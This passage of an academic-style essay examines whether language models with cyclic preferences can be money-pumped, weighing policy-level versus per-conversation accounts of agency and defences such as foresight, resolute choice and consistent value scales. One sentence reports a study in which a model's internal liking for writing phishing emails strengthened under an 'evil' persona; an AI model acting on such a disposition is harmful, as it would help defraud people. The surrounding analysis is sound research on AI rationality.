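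Probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose writers discussing the chance of rain tomorrow most often put it at 70%, while writers discussing the chance of a dry day most often put it at 40%. A model that gives the most likely number in each case will pay 70 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and 40 cents for a $1 ticket on a dry day, so it spends $1.10 and gets $1 back whatever the weather.

These examples show that next-word prediction can lead to incoherence, but "bound to" is too strong. If every reviewer had ranked the laptops A, B, C, a perfect predictor would have done the same. The portfolio experiment by Buchanan and Foster, where choices almost never cycled, is a hard test for the claim, because a single-token answer is about as close to pure next-word choice as a deployed model gets. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-weight model to follow a utility function of their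 choosing,

V = μ − βR

where μ is a portfolio's expected return, R is the average of its squared return, and β sets how much the model dislikes risk. The model's choices then matched the intended risk tolerance with high precision. It was still producing one token at a time.

Portfolios described by two numbers are an easy case, since a simple formula can rank them. A model has more ways to form circular preferences among laptops that differ in price, battery and screen, or among the people in the path of a runaway car that Chawla and colleagues asked about. Even with portfolios, Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option on the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and that adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and the instability affected choices only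 when two options were nearly tied. A weaker version of the claim therefore seems quite plausible, namely that a model will be incoherent somewhere among all the questions one could put to it. But a model that cycles only among near-ties will pay only tiny fees, so its incoherence could cost its owner almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to give better answers by rewarding good ones, and its scores then reflect what earned rewards as well as what people tend to write. The fact that the model produces the next word therefore no longer implies that its scores estimate how likely text is. But rewards don't guarantee coherence. If raters with the same three rankings as the reviewers grade each comparison separately and the majority decides the reward, the training will teach the model the same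 cycle.

Before answering, a model can assign weights to price, battery and screen and add up the scores. Any fixed set of weights produces a ranking without cycles, which may partly explain why Tak and colleagues found models more consistent when they used more reasoning tokens. But the weights exist only in the conversation where the model wrote them down. If it gives battery life the most weight in one conversation and the screen the most in the next, its choices can form a cycle even when each is well reasoned. The policy argument therefore needs a measured cycle in a particular model, because the general claim about next-word prediction doesn't establish that one exists.

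### The owner's account

The owner's-loss argument starts from the fact that the firm paid $1 three times and ended up with the laptop it already had. It lost $3 whether one agent or three made the purchases. Buchanan and Foster explain why this matters when a principal delegates to a model. She can't specify in advance what she would want in every decision the model might face, so she gives it the authority to choose and has to accept whatever preferences it has.

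The argument also covers cases that the policy argument does not. Suppose a firm sends each conversation to whichever of three developers' models is cheapest that day. Buchanan and Foster found that risk aversion varied between developers, so the same menu could lead to quite different portfolios. The three models could each be consistent and still together complete the loop. The firm would then have lost $3 and have good reason to stop using the arrangement, even though no single policy had accepted all three swaps.

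This breadth has a drawback, because the same reasoning applies to a shop with three clerks who disagree. Each clerk works one day, and the trader visits every day.

| Day | Clerk's ranking, best first | Swap the clerk accepts for $1 | Swap the clerk would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | C, A, B | A for C | C for B |
| Tuesday | B, C, A | C for B | B for A |
| Wednesday | A, B, C | B for A | A for C |

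By Wednesday evening the shop has A again and is $3 poorer. It is exploitable by the owner's standard, even though none of the clerks has cyclic preferences and each made a trade that was sensible by their own ranking. The same standard would count two bettors with a joint account as one exploitable agent. A money-pump argument was supposed to show that somebody's preferences are irrational. The owner's-loss argument doesn't show that, though it does show that the shop should agree on a price list.

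Game theorists can also use the same kind of model for the clerks and the forgetful man. Tewolde and colleagues, in the paper with the driver example, note that a team whose members share a goal but can't easily communicate can be modelled as a single "meta-player" with imperfect recall.

The policy argument distinguishes the three clerks from instances of a model with a cyclic policy, because it predicts what happens when the trader makes all three offers to the same clerk. Monday's clerk would swap A for C and then refuse to swap C for B, even if she had forgotten the first trade, so the loop would stop there. The other two would each stop it at a different point. With a cyclic policy, any instance would accept any of the three offers, so it makes no difference which instance gets which. This holds only if the instructions stay the same. A firm that tells the model to act as an economist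 in one conversation and as an engineer in the next has changed the policy, and the two instances may have different preferences, as the clerks do, without the firm realising it.

A model that answers at a temperature of 1 and randomly draws one of three consistent rankings for each conversation is an intermediate case. It would complete the loop in about 30% of attempts. Calling this policy one agent with cyclic preferences is a stretch, because the cycle would end if the model always used the same ranking, but the model's owner still loses money every time a loop is completed.

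## The case for counting each conversation as a separate agent

One person puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.4. A bookmaker charges the first person 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from the second for 40 cents. If it rains, he collects $1 from the second person and gives it to the first. If it stays dry, neither ticket pays. He makes 20 cents either way.

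Neither bettor acted irrationally. Each got a price that was fair by their own estimate, and no set of bets at those estimates could guarantee a loss to either of them alone. The Dutch book appears only when someone adds their bets together. It would disappear if the two shared their estimates and weighted them equally, because both would then settle on 0.5 and turn the bookmaker down.

On the separate-agents view, three fresh conversations with a language model are like these bettors. The trader made $3 because three agents disagreed, which can happen even if none of them has cyclic preferences.

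### One person at two times

In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), the philosopher David Christensen used pairs of bettors like these against a popular argument for conditionalization. Many philosophers accept this rule, under which a person who learns E should then believe H exactly as strongly as she previously believed H on the supposition that E was true. The argument was that a bookie can offer anyone who breaks the rule a series of bets, at different times, that add up to a sure loss.

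Christensen did not object to Dutch books in which all the bets come at once. But he showed that Dutch books spread over time are equivalent to Dutch books against two people, one with the earlier opinions and one with the later. Nobody thinks two people are irrational just because they disagree. So the sure loss can't be what makes the single person irrational, and anyone who calls her irrational needs another reason why she should agree with her earlier self.

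*Time-Slice Rationality* takes a similar idea much further. A time-slice is a person at one moment, and Hedden holds that rationality requires no more agreement between two time-slices of one person than between two people. On this view, what you ought to believe now depends on your present state of mind, and your past opinions matter only through their effects on it.

Hedden gives an example of a Dutch book over time. A woman thinks E is 50% likely and that H is 75% likely if E is true, but if she learns E, she will put H at 65%. A bookie offers her three bets, two now and the third only if E turns out to be true, and adds a penny to each to tempt her. She considers each bet fair when he offers it.

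| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Bet 3 | −$35 | +$65 | not offered |
| Total, before the pennies | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Hedden compares the bettor's earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. The earlier self estimates that the third bet loses $10 on average if E is true, and the later self estimates that the first two have lost $5. Each would like the other to refuse her bets, but neither has any reason to refuse her own. We don't usually call the prisoners irrational, individually or as a pair, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call the two selves irrational either.

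The theory suits an agent without memory. Hedden borrows a story about a traveller to Shangri La whose route depends on a coin toss. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memory of the journey with one of the mountains. A traveller who went by the mountains should therefore be only 50% sure of it once she arrives, even if she was certain on the way. The third conversation in the running example is in the same position, so by Hedden's standard the earlier trades have no bearing on what that instance should do.

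### Objections to Christensen and Hedden

Skyrms (1993), in *Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments*, replies to Christensen and other sceptics that coherence over time is a property of a strategy, not of two sets of opinions that a person happens to hold on different days. A strategy includes both what she believes today and how she would revise it after learning something. Two strangers usually have no joint strategy, which may be why nobody blames them for their joint loss. A language model has something like one, since its weights fix how it would answer in every conversation, so this reply leads back to the policy argument.

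Hedden's theory can accommodate part of this. In one version, a person must not, at any given moment, be disposed to abandon her current opinions for others. This rule still concerns a single moment, because she has the disposition at that moment.

That version makes it harder to use the theory to excuse a language model. In the first conversation, the trader asks only about A and C. But if that instance would also choose B over C and A over B when asked, it already has cyclic preferences. Treating the other two conversations as separate agents doesn't remove the cycle, so the separate-agents view works only if each conversation is consistent by itself.

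Hedden prefers a stricter version, in which a given body of evidence supports exactly one set of opinions. He describes Frank, a physicist who keeps switching between interpretations of quantum mechanics during a day, and a conference in Frankfurt where physicists defend those same interpretations against each other. Frank seems irrational, but the physicists at the conference don't. Hedden thinks this is because they have different evidence, and that if they all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

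Suppose two instances receive identical prompts, and one puts the probability of rain at 0.6 while the other puts it at 0.4. On this version, at least one of them falls short of ideal rationality, even if they are separate agents. Hedden is writing about beliefs here and leaves preferences for later work. Two shoppers can rank laptops differently because they like different things, but instances that choose for one firm aren't supposed to have tastes of their own. Which laptop suits the firm is closer to a question of evidence than of taste, and the three prompts differ only in what the firm holds and what the trader offers.

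Other critics think rationality must include some rules that apply across time. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of earning a degree, which requires sticking to a chosen subject for years. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one such rule, that people should fill in the details of their partial plans. Podgorski (2016) defends rules for mental processes that take time, such as reasoning. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that such rules for reasoning may exist, but that they derive from more basic rules about single moments.

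These objections have some force within a conversation, where a model can make a plan in its first reply and carry it out in its tenth, but very little across fresh contexts. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, which finds compelling reasons on both sides of the question, calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any rule about a single moment. If every instance is consistent by itself, a rule against completing the money pump would have to be irreducibly diachronic, and no instance could knowingly follow it.

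### From bets to swaps

The three clerks with the rankings C-A-B, B-C-A and A-B-C closed the loop although each was consistent, but this works only if the trader takes the right offer to each clerk. There are six ways to give each clerk one of the three swaps, and two of them close the loop, so a trader who assigned the swaps at random would succeed a third of the time. With a cyclic policy, the loop closes under any assignment.

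Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma only partly applies to swaps. A bettor's gains and losses on her own bets don't depend on whether anyone else bets, but a swap is worth paying for only if the buyer keeps the good. The instance with the ranking C-A-B pays $1 for C. If it knew that two other instances were about to trade C away and bring back A, it would refuse, because it would be paying to end up where it started. The second instance would refuse too, since it ranks A last and the third instance is going to buy A. Only the third would go ahead regardless. The first two trades are therefore defensible only if the instances making them don't know what is coming, and instances that start with a fresh context don't.

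### A test for separate rankings

The separate-agents view makes the testable prediction that the model's preferences are transitive within each conversation and that the cycle appears only when answers from different conversations are pooled.

To check this, the tester opens many conversations and asks in each one whether the model prefers A or B, B or C, and C or A. Asking for a ranked list wouldn't work, because a list can't contain a cycle. Coin flips would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so the share of conversations with transitive answers has to be well above 75% to mean much.

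If nearly all the conversations are transitive, their rankings differ, and the pooled majorities form a cycle, then the model is behaving like the clerks. If the cycle appears inside individual conversations, each of those conversations is exploitable by itself, even when counted as a separate agent. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings, which makes the first result plausible. But they asked about one pair at a time, so the model's answers can't show which ranking, if any, it would follow throughout a conversation.

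The test can mislead if a model makes its later answers fit its first. Suppose that a model in a fresh context always picks C over A, B over C and A over B, but keeps its later answers in a conversation consistent with the first. Every conversation will look transitive. One that opens with an offer to swap A for C might give the ranking C-A-B, one that opens with C for B might give B-C-A, and one that opens with B for A might give A-B-C. These are the same rankings the clerks had, but here the opening offer determines the ranking, so the trader can complete the cycle every time by making each offer in a new conversation. The 67-cent ceiling for mixtures of consistent rankings doesn't apply, because it assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the offer.

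A tester can detect this by asking about the pairs in random order and checking whether the rankings appear in the same proportions whichever pair comes first. If the proportions shift so that the first answer always favours the trader, the model had no settled ranking when the conversation began.

The tester can also fork a conversation by sending the same history three times, each time with a different swap at the end. This puts all three offers to the same instance, which considers each one with no memory of the other two. An instance that has a consistent ranking will accept at most two of them.

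Hedden discusses a fork in which a teleporter destroys a woman in New York and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. He argues that we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence, without deciding whether either is the original woman. Similarly, the tester can check whether the answers in the three branches fit one ranking without deciding whether the branches are one agent.

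### What has the preferences

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies this quasi-agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, not with the abstract model or the hardware.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys the candidates for the agent and reports three reasons Chalmers gives for rejecting the model itself: it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server also handles other people's conversations.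 An online essay, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world.

This leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, and the thread, which is much the same except that it survives a change of model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance because a model stores intermediate results for each token it reads or writes, and later steps draw on them. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. If a different model took over, it would have to build its own intermediate results from the transcript and might produce a different rhyme.

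This is fairly good evidence for counting the conversations as separate agents. The second conversation in the running example doesn't even have a transcript of the first, so nothing like the plan to write "rabbit" could carry over.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas, which are stable characters that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal for how much a model likes a task. For writing a phishing email, the signal was weak when the model was in its usual assistant persona and strong when it was in an "evil" one. If preferences change with the persona, they might belong to the persona. One view is that a mind is a stretch of a single conversation in which one persona is active. The other is that a mind is the machinery in the model that produces a given persona, so the same mind is present in every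 conversation where that persona appears.

| What has the preferences | Who accepted the three swaps |
|---|---|
| The model | One agent |
| The hardware | One agent or several, depending on which servers handled the requests |
| The model as it runs in one conversation | Three agents |
| The conversation thread | Three agents, even if the model changes partway through one |
| A persona within one conversation | At least three agents |
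| A persona across all of a model's conversations | One agent, if the persona was the same each time |

Chalmers's answer is enough to support the separate-agents view. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticizes Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of these conversations and leaving out phenomenology (what experience is like). This omission hardly matters for money pumps, because a pump requires only something that accepts and refuses offers.

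A more serious problem is that coherence is often one of the reasons for preferring one candidate to another. Chalmers lists it among the things to look for in whatever we are talking to. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Beckmann and Butlin also discuss, look for entities whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires would predict. But if we split a model into several agents whenever its choices don't fit one ranking, no agent could turn out to have cyclic preferences, because we would split any agent that seemed to have them. To avoid this circularity, the separate-agents view needs a boundary that we can draw without looking at the choices, such as the start of a new conversation. A change of persona is a less secure boundary, unless the tester can detect it from the model's internal activity.

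There may be no single right way to count the agents. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, considers cases in which it is unclear whether there is one agent or several at the same moment, as when a firm runs all three conversations at once. The count matters because an agent who believes both a statement and its negation is irrational, but two agents who believe one each are not. Hedden rejects the criteria he considers for settling the count and concludes that there are vastly more agents than we usually suppose. Which ones we should attend to then depends on our purposes. On this account, each conversation is an agent and the three together could be another. A firm worried about its bank balance should attend to the three together, while someone who wants to know whether the third answer was a mistake should attend to the third conversation.

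### Roles

Andrews recommends testing a model in one fixed role because, he says, it isn't clear that probabilities should be consistent across distinct roles. He says much the same about spending and investment choices. A tester can ask about groceries in one batch and retirement savings in the next, but should check for consistency within each batch.

However, Andrews's advice doesn't make every conversation a separate agent. He counts inconsistencies that appear when a tester rewords the same question. One of his formal results assumes that each choice depends only on the prices and income in that question, so earlier choices don't influence later ones, yet he still treats the choices as one decision-maker's. His unit is the model in a role, which is close to a persona that spans conversations. If the firm gives the model the same role for all three swaps, then by his standard the loop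 is evidence that a single agent is inconsistent.

### What the conversations share

The main reply to the separate-agents view is that the three instances, unlike two strangers at a bookmaker's, have the same weights, instructions and owner.

Three instances can share weights and still be separate agents. If the weights give every instance the same cyclic dispositions, each instance is defective on its own, even without combining the conversations. If the weights lead different instances to different consistent rankings, the loop comes from disagreement between instances, like the disagreement between the bettors. The shared-weights reply is strongest when the model's ranking depends on the first question. Each conversation is then consistent after it starts, but any instance would have accepted any of the three swaps as its first offer. Here it seems right to blame the policy, because the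 instance had no ranking of its own before the trader made an offer.

If the instances have the same instructions and the same facts about the laptops, nothing justifies their different rankings, and by Hedden's stricter version, at least one of them is at fault. But that instance is at fault for misjudging the laptops, as one juror might misjudge the evidence, and not for having cyclic preferences. It would be at fault even if the trader had never completed the cycle of trades.

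The objection about the common owner resembles one that Hedden considers to his own view. Prisoners don't care about each other, the objection goes, whereas a person cares about her future self. Hedden replies that her earlier and later selves lose money because they disagree about how best to serve the interests they share. Three instances that buy for one firm are in the same position, so having a common owner doesn't make them one agent.

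## Which defences against a money pump need memory

The policy argument and the separate-agents view differ on what causes the $3 loss. On the policy argument, the trader profits because the model's preferences are circular, and on the separate-agents view, because no instance knows about the other two trades. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because some agents without memory are not at risk, and telling an agent what it lacked does not always make it safe. We can see both points by working out what an agent has to know to use each of the known defences against money pumps.

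### Foresight

An agent with foresight needs a list of the coming offers so that it can reason backwards from the last one, which economists call backward induction. In the running example, it would work out this way that it should take C and stop. This doesn't require memory, because a fresh context can contain the list along with the current offer. The agent must also predict its own later answers, which should be easier for a language model than for a person, since the later instances run on the same weights.

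The list alone is not enough. Gustafsson describes a "naive" chooser who looks over all the available plans, picks one with an acceptable result, and never asks whether she will stick to it. If her preferences are cyclic, she may aim for B and accept the first two swaps. When the trader then offers A for B, she has already lost the chance to keep A for free, and she pays again.

Gustafsson also built a pump that works on agents who do reason backwards. The agent starts with A, and the trader announces three offers in advance, adding that he will leave as soon as she accepts one:

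1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second therefore means getting C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first therefore means getting B. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays the dollar and the trader leaves. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If gaining or losing a penny doesn't change her preferences, she pays more than $1,000,000 at the first offer in a longer version.

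Putting the payment first also answers a worry about backward induction. In another of Gustafsson's pumps, the trader repeats refused offers, and the argument relies on the demanding assumption that the agent would still trust her own rationality after choosing irrationally. When her first choice ends the game, the argument assumes only that she would trust her rationality at points she could reach without choosing irrationally.

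Suppose the trader makes the same three offers to a language model in fresh contexts, without the list. The model refuses the first because it has no reason to pay a dollar for something it already has. It refuses B because it prefers A, then accepts C, so its principal ends up with a better laptop at no cost. This pump works on an agent with foresight but fails on one without it, and the standard pump does the reverse. A trader who knows the model's preferences can run either pump by choosing whether to announce his offers, so the extra information doesn't make a cyclic ranking safe.

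### Resolute choice

A resolute agent sticks to a plan that she wouldn't follow if she hadn't adopted it. If she decides at the start to refuse every offer, she keeps A and all her money, even against the pump with the payment at the start. But she has to remember the plan, which a stateless model can't do from one conversation to the next.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the simplest, the agent follows her plan even when she would prefer not to. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against one's overall preference at the moment of choice. In another version, the agent revises her preferences to fit the plan. He replies that if she needs new preferences to escape the pump, something was wrong with the old ones. In a third, she cannot deviate from the plan once she has adopted it. He finds it implausible that people can do this, and he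 adds that it gives her an option at the start that the original problem didn't include.

For software, the last two defences are routine engineering, since a developer can retrain a model and a firm can have a program block a trade. But Gustafsson's replies still apply. A developer who retrains a model to stop its choices from cycling has conceded that the cycle was the fault.

In two further versions, the agent cares about honouring her plan, or about not being exploited, for its own sake. At the last offer she compares B with "A less a dollar, when I could have kept A for free", and prefers B. Gustafsson objects that the chance to keep A is by then a sunk cost. A stateless model can't make this comparison anyway, because it can't know that the principal ever had A.

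The firm can write the plan into the instructions instead, so that every conversation includes it. "Refuse all swaps with this trader" works without memory. So does "if we hold C, keep it", because each prompt states the current holding. "Refuse the third swap in any series" doesn't work, because the model can't tell which swap is the third. Any plan that a stateless agent can follow is therefore a policy.

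### Remembering what one turned down

So far the agent has always preferred one good to another, but an agent may have no preference between an apple and an orange without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, adding a penny to either fruit would make it prefer that one. An agent that still has no preference after the penny is added has what philosophers call a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

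A trader may be able to exploit an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose the agent can't compare two laptops, A and B, and a dollar or two either way doesn't change this. Gustafsson's pump for this case has four offers, which the agent knows in advance, and the trader again leaves as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | What she may do under the cautious rule |
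|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to keep A | A less $1 | Accept |
| 2. Pay $2 to keep A | A less $2 | Accept or refuse |
| 3. Swap A for B | B | Accept |
| 4. Swap A and $1 for B | B less $1 | Accept or refuse |

The last column assumes she is cautious, meaning she avoids a choice that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. At the third offer, refusing could leave her with B less $1 and can't lead to anything she prefers to B, so she takes B. At the first offer, refusing could lead her to pay $2 at the second offer and can't lead to anything she prefers to A less $1, so she pays the dollar.

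Defenders of incomplete preferences answer that an agent should never choose an option worse than one she turned down earlier. She won't pay $2 if she has refused to pay $1, and she won't take B less $1 if she has turned down B. Under this rule, refusing the first offer can leave her only with A or B. Neither is worse than A less $1, and A is better, so she refuses and keeps her dollar.

Gustafsson would say that options an agent can no longer have are irrelevant to what she should choose now. At the fourth offer, A and B less $1 are incomparable, so he sees nothing irrational in taking B less $1. This is a fair objection to calling the rule a requirement of rationality, but it doesn't show that an agent can't adopt the rule. The rule's defenders argue that she loses nothing by adopting it, because it never makes her act against a preference. Their proof assumes that her strict preferences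 are transitive, that she knows the trades in advance, and that she can reason backwards.

The rule needs a record of the past, because at the fourth offer the agent has to know that it could have had B for free. A stateless model knows this only if the prompt supplies the information. A copy of the full list of offers would work as well as a memory here. The trader makes his fourth offer only after three refusals, so the model could infer from the list what it had turned down.

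### One scale of value

A consistent ranking doesn't require a list of offers, a plan or a record. For an agent that has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same offer, it is provably the only defence against a money pump.

Suppose there are finitely many goods and the trader may propose any swap at any fee. Let c(x, y) be the most the agent will pay to swap x for y. It is negative if the trader has to pay the agent. The prompt leaves out the cash balance, so c does not change as the agent loses money.

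The trader can pump this agent exactly when the values of c around some cycle of swaps add up to more than zero. If such a cycle exists, he charges the highest acceptable fee at each step, and the agent ends up with its original good and less money. Conversely, any pump is a cycle of swaps whose fees add up to more than zero. Since the agent never pays more than c for a swap, the values of c around that cycle must also add up to more than zero.

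No such cycle exists exactly when we can give every good a value v so that, for every swap,

v(y) − v(x) ≥ c(x, y)

One direction is easy to prove. If such values exist, the differences in value cancel when we add up the inequalities around any cycle. The left side is then zero, so the values of c around the cycle add up to at most zero.

For the other direction, suppose that no cycle has a positive sum. Let v(y) be the most the trader could have collected through any chain of swaps that ends in y, counting zero for the chain with no swaps. This maximum exists because cutting out the loop between two visits to the same good can't lower the total, so we need only consider the finitely many chains that never repeat a good. Now take the best chain that ends in x and add a swap from x to y. The new chain ends in y and its total is v(x) + c(x, y), which can't exceed v(y). Rearranging gives the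 inequality.

An agent without memory is therefore safe from money pumps if and only if its options can be given values such that it never pays more for a swap than the difference in value. The fee can be smaller than the difference. In the following example, the method in the proof gives A, C and B values of $0, $2 and $3.

| Swap | Most the agent will pay | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | $2 | $2 |
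| C to B | $1 | $1 |
| A to B | $2 | $3 |
| C to A | −$3 | −$2 |
| B to C | −$2 | −$1 |
| B to A | −$4 | −$3 |

This agent will pay $3 to get from A to B in two steps but only $2 to get there directly. The difference is odd, but no trader can pump the agent, because it demands $4 to go back to A, which is more than it will pay on either route.

The result confirms that, as the example of the forgetful man suggested, missing information can't by itself explain the $3 loss, because an agent that forgets just as much but keeps its fees within one scale of value loses nothing. The proof doesn't cover agents whose answers vary, and a trader with unlimited retries can still profit from an otherwise consistent agent that errs 2% of the time.

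Economists have a similar result for the purchase records from which they calculate money pump indices. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) explain that such a record contains no money pump exactly when there is a well-behaved utility function U such that every purchase maximizes U minus the amount spent. In their example, a shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when the prices are $1 and $2, and buys two of the first and one of the second when the prices are $2 and $1. In each period, a middleman can sell the shopper the chosen bundle for $5 and buy the other bundle for $4. He makes $2 in total and ends up with the stock he started with. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a middleman can extract equals the least utility, measured in money, that the shopper could have wasted under any well-behaved U.

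They also find that, in the long run, a middleman who can foresee every price and purchase does no better than one who knows only how often each price and each bundle comes up. This suggests that this kind of pump needs very little inside knowledge, at least if the trader can wait.

They also show, in support of the opposing view, that a record like this can come from a shopper with perfectly consistent preferences who reacts to out-of-date prices. The shopper in their example buys more of the pricier good in both periods, which would make sense if he were reading the other period's price list. His loss then comes from missing information. A tester can exclude this explanation for a language model by stating the fee in every offer, but a firm can't exclude it if its model looks up prices in an old file.

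### Goods the agent cannot compare

An agent without memory doesn't need complete preferences to be safe. Let A-minus be laptop A without its charger, and suppose the agent will pay up to $20 to get the charger back. Suppose also that it can't compare B with A or A-minus.

An agent that treats a gap between two options as permission to swap them freely will exchange A for B, exchange B for A-minus, and then pay $20 to turn A-minus back into A. In the notation of the proof, the sum around the cycle is 0 + 0 + 20, so the trader can pump the agent for $20 a lap. With a memory, the agent could still swap A for B freely but then refuse A-minus, because it would know it had given up A.

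Another agent keeps what it has unless the trader offers something better. It refuses to swap A for B, and if it starts with B, it refuses A-minus. No trader can pump it, although it has no memory and has the same gaps in its preferences. Every swap it accepts is an improvement, so if its strict preferences are transitive, its current good is better than everything it held before. Its current good also can't be worse than anything it turned down, because any good it refused was no better than what it held at the time, and it has since swapped only for something better.

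This agent therefore follows the rule about rejected options without remembering them, because its current holding serves as a record, which the firm's database keeps between conversations. The record doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, because at every swap in the running example the agent prefers the good it receives to the one it gives up.

As the proof requires, a scale of value exists for the agent that keeps its holding, but the agent need not have that scale in any sense. Suppose it would exchange A for B, or B for A, only if the trader added $200. If we put A-minus at $0 and A at $20, any value for B from −$180 to $220 satisfies the inequalities, given matching fees for A-minus. We use the scale to check the fees, and the agent has never settled on a value for B within that $400 range.

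Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes pursue a strategy when a better one was available. The theorems they cite don't establish this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, proved that preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms. One of these, completeness, excludes gaps in preferences by assumption, and the theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need further assumptions, such as that an agent ignores the options it turned down.

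An agent that keeps its holding can miss improvements. Suppose the trader offers B in exchange for A, and later offers a better version of A in exchange for B. The agent without memory refuses the first swap and never gets the improvement. An agent that remembers giving up A can take B and wait, since it will never accept anything worse than A in return. Memory gives the agent more freedom to trade here, but the agent was already safe without it. Keeping one's holding also works as a defence only if the holding exists and appears in the prompt. If the firm owns nothing yet, and one conversation offers A while the next offers a choice between B and A-minus, a model that turned down A may end up with A-minus.

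### Choosing a rule that nobody will remember choosing

When a firm writes a fee limit into its instructions, it chooses a rule that instances will later follow without remembering the choice. The driver who passed three identical exits was in the same position. Economists call this imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues note that imperfect recall is easier to model in AI agents than in people, because it is clear what an AI agent will and won't remember.

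Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, found that someone who chooses the best rule in advance may want to abandon it when the time comes to act. Their absent-minded driver can't tell the exits apart either, but he has only two. He gets 0 if he takes the first exit, 4 if he takes the second, and 1 if he passes both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is

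p² + 4p(1 − p)

The driver's best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which gives him an average payoff of 4/3. But when he reaches an exit, he calculates a 60% chance that it is the first. If he could then reset the rule for this exit and any later one, he would exit with probability 2/3. Using that rule from the start would average only 1. The only rule he would never want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19, less than the original plan.

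Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), deny that there is a paradox. In their view, the driver at an exit controls only what he does there, and he can coordinate with himself only at the planning stage. If he takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, exiting and driving on are both worth 8/5 to him, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that he only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), reply that these assumptions are plausible but are not the only way to understand the problem.

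This closely resembles the dispute about instances and policies. If an instance controls only its own answer, it should treat the other conversations as fixed, as if they belonged to other agents. If its reasoning determines how every instance with the same prompt will answer, it is choosing a policy. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a reading by Isbell in which the decision maker is an organization whose agents share the same interests and receive instructions in advance. This reading suits a firm particularly well, and under it the firm has a real planning stage even though no instance does.

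Planning in advance matters because instances that choose separately can miss a better joint outcome. Suppose one instance decides whether to buy a laptop and another, in a separate conversation, decides whether to buy the only charger that fits it. Each purchase is worthless without the other. If both instances refuse, neither could do better by changing only its own answer, however valuable the pair would be. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that such outcomes can be arbitrarily worse than the best overall strategy.

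An agent without memory can also lose money through its beliefs. In a case adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein, a firm flips a fair coin and opens one conversation if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. In each conversation, the model can accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If it assigns heads a probability of 1/2 because the coin is fair, it values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. Accepting every time wins $1.10 on heads and loses $2 on tails, for an average loss of 45 cents per flip. If the model instead reasons that only a third of such conversations follow heads, it refuses.

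Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", although the loss occurs only on average. The instance's preferences are ordinary, so the fault lies in how it accounts for conversations it can't remember. The firm can avoid the problem without deciding which belief is correct, because it can work out in advance that always accepting loses money.

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the decision maker can't use any outside device to keep track of what he would otherwise forget. A stateless model that trades for a firm is better placed than their driver because it can use such a device, a database of holdings. Numbered exits would solve the driver's problem in the same way, by letting him see which exit he had reached.

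### Knowing the trades in advance

Gustafsson's condition that the agent must know the whole set-up in advance makes sense for judging whether a set of preferences is irrational. It is much less clear that someone predicting what an artificial agent will do can assume the agent has that knowledge.

A case from the debate over incomplete preferences shows why memory matters. An agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preference gap between A and C. It owns none of them and must first choose between A and C. It picks C, pays a cent to swap C for B, then pays another cent to swap B for A. It ends up with A, but two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. A rule of keeping what it has unless offered something better doesn't help, because each swap gave it something it preferred.

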